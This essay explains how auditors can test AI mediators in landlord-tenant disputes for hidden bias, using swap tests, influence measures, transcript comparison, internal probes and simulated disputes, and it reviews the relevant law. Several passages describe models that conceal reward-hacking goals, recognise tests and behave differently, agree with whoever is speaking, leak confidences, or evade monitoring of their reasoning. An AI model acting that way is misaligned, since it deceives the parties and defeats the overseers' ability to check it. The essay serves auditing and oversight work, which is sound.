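In a system like the Habermas Machine, the auditor can find the source of the lean by scoring every candidate statement as well as the winner. If the candidates average 50 and the winners 56, the lean comes from the predicted rankings or the voting rule. If the candidates already average 56, it comes from how the statements were written.

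A mediator may pass with evenly divided groups and still ignore someone who is outnumbered four to one, so the auditor should also try uneven groups. The designers have to specify in advance what the right result would be. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues checked group statements by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measuring how close the group's statement was to the majority's and the minority's opinions. This works less well for the best compromises, which may rest on an idea that no participant expressed.

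### Taking one person's contribution away

Another way to measure influence is to delete one participant's opinion, run the mediator again, and see how far the draft moves. The auditor must first run it several times with nothing deleted. If two drafts from identical opinions typically differ by 4 points on the scale, a 3-point movement after a deletion is weak evidence of influence.

This test can make influential people look powerless. Suppose two of five housemates both argue that the landlord should pay for the carpet. Deleting either one changes nothing, because the other has made the same point, but deleting both moves the draft by 20 points. The Shapley value, a calculation from game theory, corrects for this by adding the participants in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes. Whichever of the two is added first moves the draft by 20 points and the other moves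 it by none, so each gets credit for 10. Five participants can form only 32 different groups, counting the empty one, so the full calculation is practical.

When a dispute involves only one landlord and one tenant, the auditor can test influence by removing a piece of evidence, since removing a person would leave no dispute. If removing the landlord's £150 cleaning invoice changes the proposed payment by £20, while removing the tenant's £150 cleaning receipt changes it by £110, the auditor should ask why. The difference may be justified, for example because the invoice is for a different flat, since contributions should have equal influence only when they deserve equal weight.

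Larger consultations need a test for groups. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) audited how well a short list of questions for a panel of experts represented the people who had proposed them. Its standard was justified representation. If 200 participants may ask ten questions, any 20 who want the same question are enough to deserve one, and the list fails if it includes nothing that any member of such a group wanted. The researchers compared questions that human moderators had chosen in past deliberations with questions selected by an algorithm and summary questions written by language models. They saw both promise and limitations in the language models' questions. The standard is low, since the whole group of 20 counts as represented if a single member is satisfied.

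### Comparing the private conversations

A mediator exerts much of its influence in caucus, the private sessions where neither party can see what the mediator tells the other. An auditor with both transcripts can compare what the mediator told each side about the law, the likely award and the other party's intentions, and flag contradictions such as two different forecasts of the award. If the mediator warned the landlord that the tenant was about to file a claim, the tenant's transcript should contain something to support that.

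The auditor can also count how often the mediator asks each party to give ground. For example, 60% of its suggestions to the tenant might be to accept less, while only 20% of its suggestions to the landlord are to offer more. The tenant may simply have made the more unrealistic demand, so the auditor would have to repeat the count with the sides exchanged. Exchanging the sides is also a good way to catch a model that agrees with whoever is talking, because it will make concessions in the two transcripts that can't both be right.

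Confidentiality requires some differences between the transcripts. The auditor can test whether the mediator keeps confidences by running the tenant's session many times, half of them after the landlord has admitted in caucus that the carpet was eleven years old. If the mediator asks the tenant about the carpet's age more often after the admission, it has leaked what the landlord said.

Comparing transcripts will not reveal a mistake that the mediator repeats to both parties. If it tells both the landlord and the tenant that the tenant is responsible for ordinary wear, its statements will be consistent, but the tenant will lose money.

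### Looking inside the model

A mediator that says it never assesses the merits may still do so internally. The auditor can run the mediator on thousands of decided disputes and train a simple statistical model, called a probe, to predict the tribunal's award from the mediator's internal activity. If the probe predicts well, that activity contains the information needed to estimate the award.

A successful probe doesn't establish that the mediator has made an estimate, because anyone who has read the receipts and the tenancy agreement could work out an award without having done so. The auditor also has to change the activity that the probe reads, so that it corresponds to £400 instead of £900, and see whether the proposals change too. If they do, the mediator is using something like an estimate. If they don't, the auditor may have found knowledge that the mediator never uses, or may have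 changed the wrong part of the model.

The best-known trial of such methods is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models that scored it and to conceal that goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three teams could study the model's internals and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

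An outside auditor of a commercial mediator will usually be in the fourth team's position, because companies seldom let outsiders examine a model's internals. The trial was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers had planted a goal for the teams to find. A mediator's lean may be a weak tendency learned from thousands of documents, with no single goal behind it. Swap tests are better suited to detecting this kind of lean, because they measure its effect on the proposals whatever the cause.

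### Practising on simulated disputes

All these tests need many disputes. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* describes AgentMediation, a system that could supply them. It starts from 330 real civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. Language models play the parties and the mediator, who proposes a solution, bargains with the parties for up to five rounds and then states final terms. The researchers have generated more than 14,000 mediations this way. With the default settings, all parties accepted the terms in 82% of cases.

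The system lets a researcher assign a party a bargaining style. When one randomly chosen party was told to compete, putting its own interests first, the success rate fell to 29%. When all the parties were told to accommodate the others, 97% of cases settled, but the parties' satisfaction was slightly lower than with the default settings. To find out whether the mediator rewards pushiness, an auditor could make the landlord competitive and the tenant accommodating, then swap their styles. Some of the difference would come from the bargaining itself, so the auditor should also run the disputes without a mediator.

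None of the published measures records whether the mediator favours one party, so the auditor would have to add one, for example by recording how much of the disputed sum each party receives. The existing measures include success, satisfaction, consensus and the risk of a lawsuit, and a language model does some of the scoring. On satisfaction, the model agreed only weakly with legal experts (0.358, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the experts agreed with one another about as weakly (0.344). Agreement was better on the risk of a lawsuit, at 0.672.

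The court's database leaves out what people said in the mediations, to protect their privacy, so the researchers could not compare their simulations with real transcripts. Instead, they asked legal experts to reconstruct 20 mediations and other experts to compare these with the simulated ones on 18 points. Most comparisons were ties. The experts preferred the reconstructions most often on the mediator's awareness of fairness, choosing the reconstruction in five disputes and the simulation in two. Twenty disputes are too few to conclude much from this, but a weakness on this point would matter in a test of fairness.

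Simulated parties may also behave differently from real ones. If the same model plays the tenant and the mediator, a bias towards landlords could make the mediator propose too little and the tenant accept it, and the audit would record the tenant as satisfied. Using a different company's model for the parties would help. The mediator's knowledge of the law needs a separate check, because a mediator that overlooks the rule on ordinary wear will favour landlords even if it has no opinion about them. The default model cited only 30% of the legal provisions that human experts had listed for each case, and 36% when it could search a legal database.

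### Models that recognise a test

An audit is of little use if the mediator recognises it and behaves differently. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become more capable since then. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. The company calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

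A mediator can behave differently in tests than in live disputes without scheming. If its training rewarded balance on short, tidy test cases, it may have learned to be balanced only on similar cases. An auditor can make tests harder to recognize by using past disputes, keeping their spelling mistakes and irrelevant complaints, and changing only the details under test. The auditor can also compare the test results with live cases. If tenants receive 68% of the deposit in tests and 63% in live disputes with similar evidence, the company should explain the difference.

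Comparing live cases requires access to confidential sessions, and parties may admit less if they expect an auditor to read what they say. A better arrangement is for the auditor to run the tests on the company's computers and take away only totals, which must cover enough disputes that nobody can work out what happened in any one of them. The auditor also has to choose the cases, because the company could leave out its worst ones.

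Asking the parties whether the mediator was fair can't replace a swap test. A tenant who receives £870 instead of £900 has no second version of the dispute to compare with the first, and may rate the mediator as completely fair. Surveys may still help build trust, which is worth having in a mediator. An article by Stanford Graduate School of Business on Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study of perceived slant quotes Andrew Hall's suggestion that companies measure users' perceptions and adjust their models accordingly, which could make the models more widely trusted.

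### What the law and the profession require

The European Union's AI Act (2024) lists AI for courts as a high-risk use. This covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", which includes mediation. The Act's preamble limits the second group to systems for dispute resolution bodies whose proceedings have legal effects for the parties. A signed settlement is a contract, so it normally has such effects.

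On a plain reading of the Act, a mediator's stance affects whether it counts as high-risk. A mediator that estimates an award of £900 has interpreted the facts and applied the law, even if it never tells anyone the figure. One that only arranges meetings and carries offers probably hasn't, and the Act exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural tasks. Companies therefore have a reason to claim that their mediator has no view of the merits, which gives regulators a reason to test the claim.

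Under the Act, the high-risk rules were originally due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments later backed that date. The rules require the provider to examine its training data for bias, keep logs, enable human oversight and document the system's accuracy. They do not require the provider to run a swap test or publish the size of any lean. Whether or not a system is high-risk, a separate rule requires its provider to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

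American law was written for human mediators. The Uniform Mediation Act, a model law that about a dozen states have adopted, defines a mediator as "an individual who conducts a mediation". The Act protects what people say in mediation from use in court, but it may not cover a session run entirely by software. A landlord who admits the carpet's age to an AI may therefore have less protection than one who tells a human mediator. The Act also requires mediators to disclose facts that could affect their impartiality, such as a financial interest or an existing relationship with a party. An optional clause requires them to be impartial unless the parties, knowing those facts, agree otherwise. Under that clause, a mediator from a tenants' union could have a declared position if the landlord accepted it.

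Professional standards go further on AI, although they are voluntary unless a court or a contract adopts them. The International Council for Online Dispute Resolution's 2022 standards require providers to tell all parties the sources and methods behind any data that influences an AI's decision. They also call for people to audit systems for bias and share the findings with users. The American Model Standards of 2005 don't mention AI, but their duty to disclose conflicts of interest would naturally cover a company that earns monthly fees from a landlord with 300 flats.

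None of these rules requires a mediator to reveal its opinion of a particular dispute, so a company could meet them while withholding the £900. It could still tell the parties what an audit had found. For example, it might report that the mediator's proposals in 1,760 mirrored disputes favoured tenants by an average of 0.3 percentage points, and that the true figure is probably between 0.4 points in landlords' favour and 1.0 in tenants'. On a £1,200 deposit, that range runs from about £5 in the landlord's favour to £12 in the tenant's.
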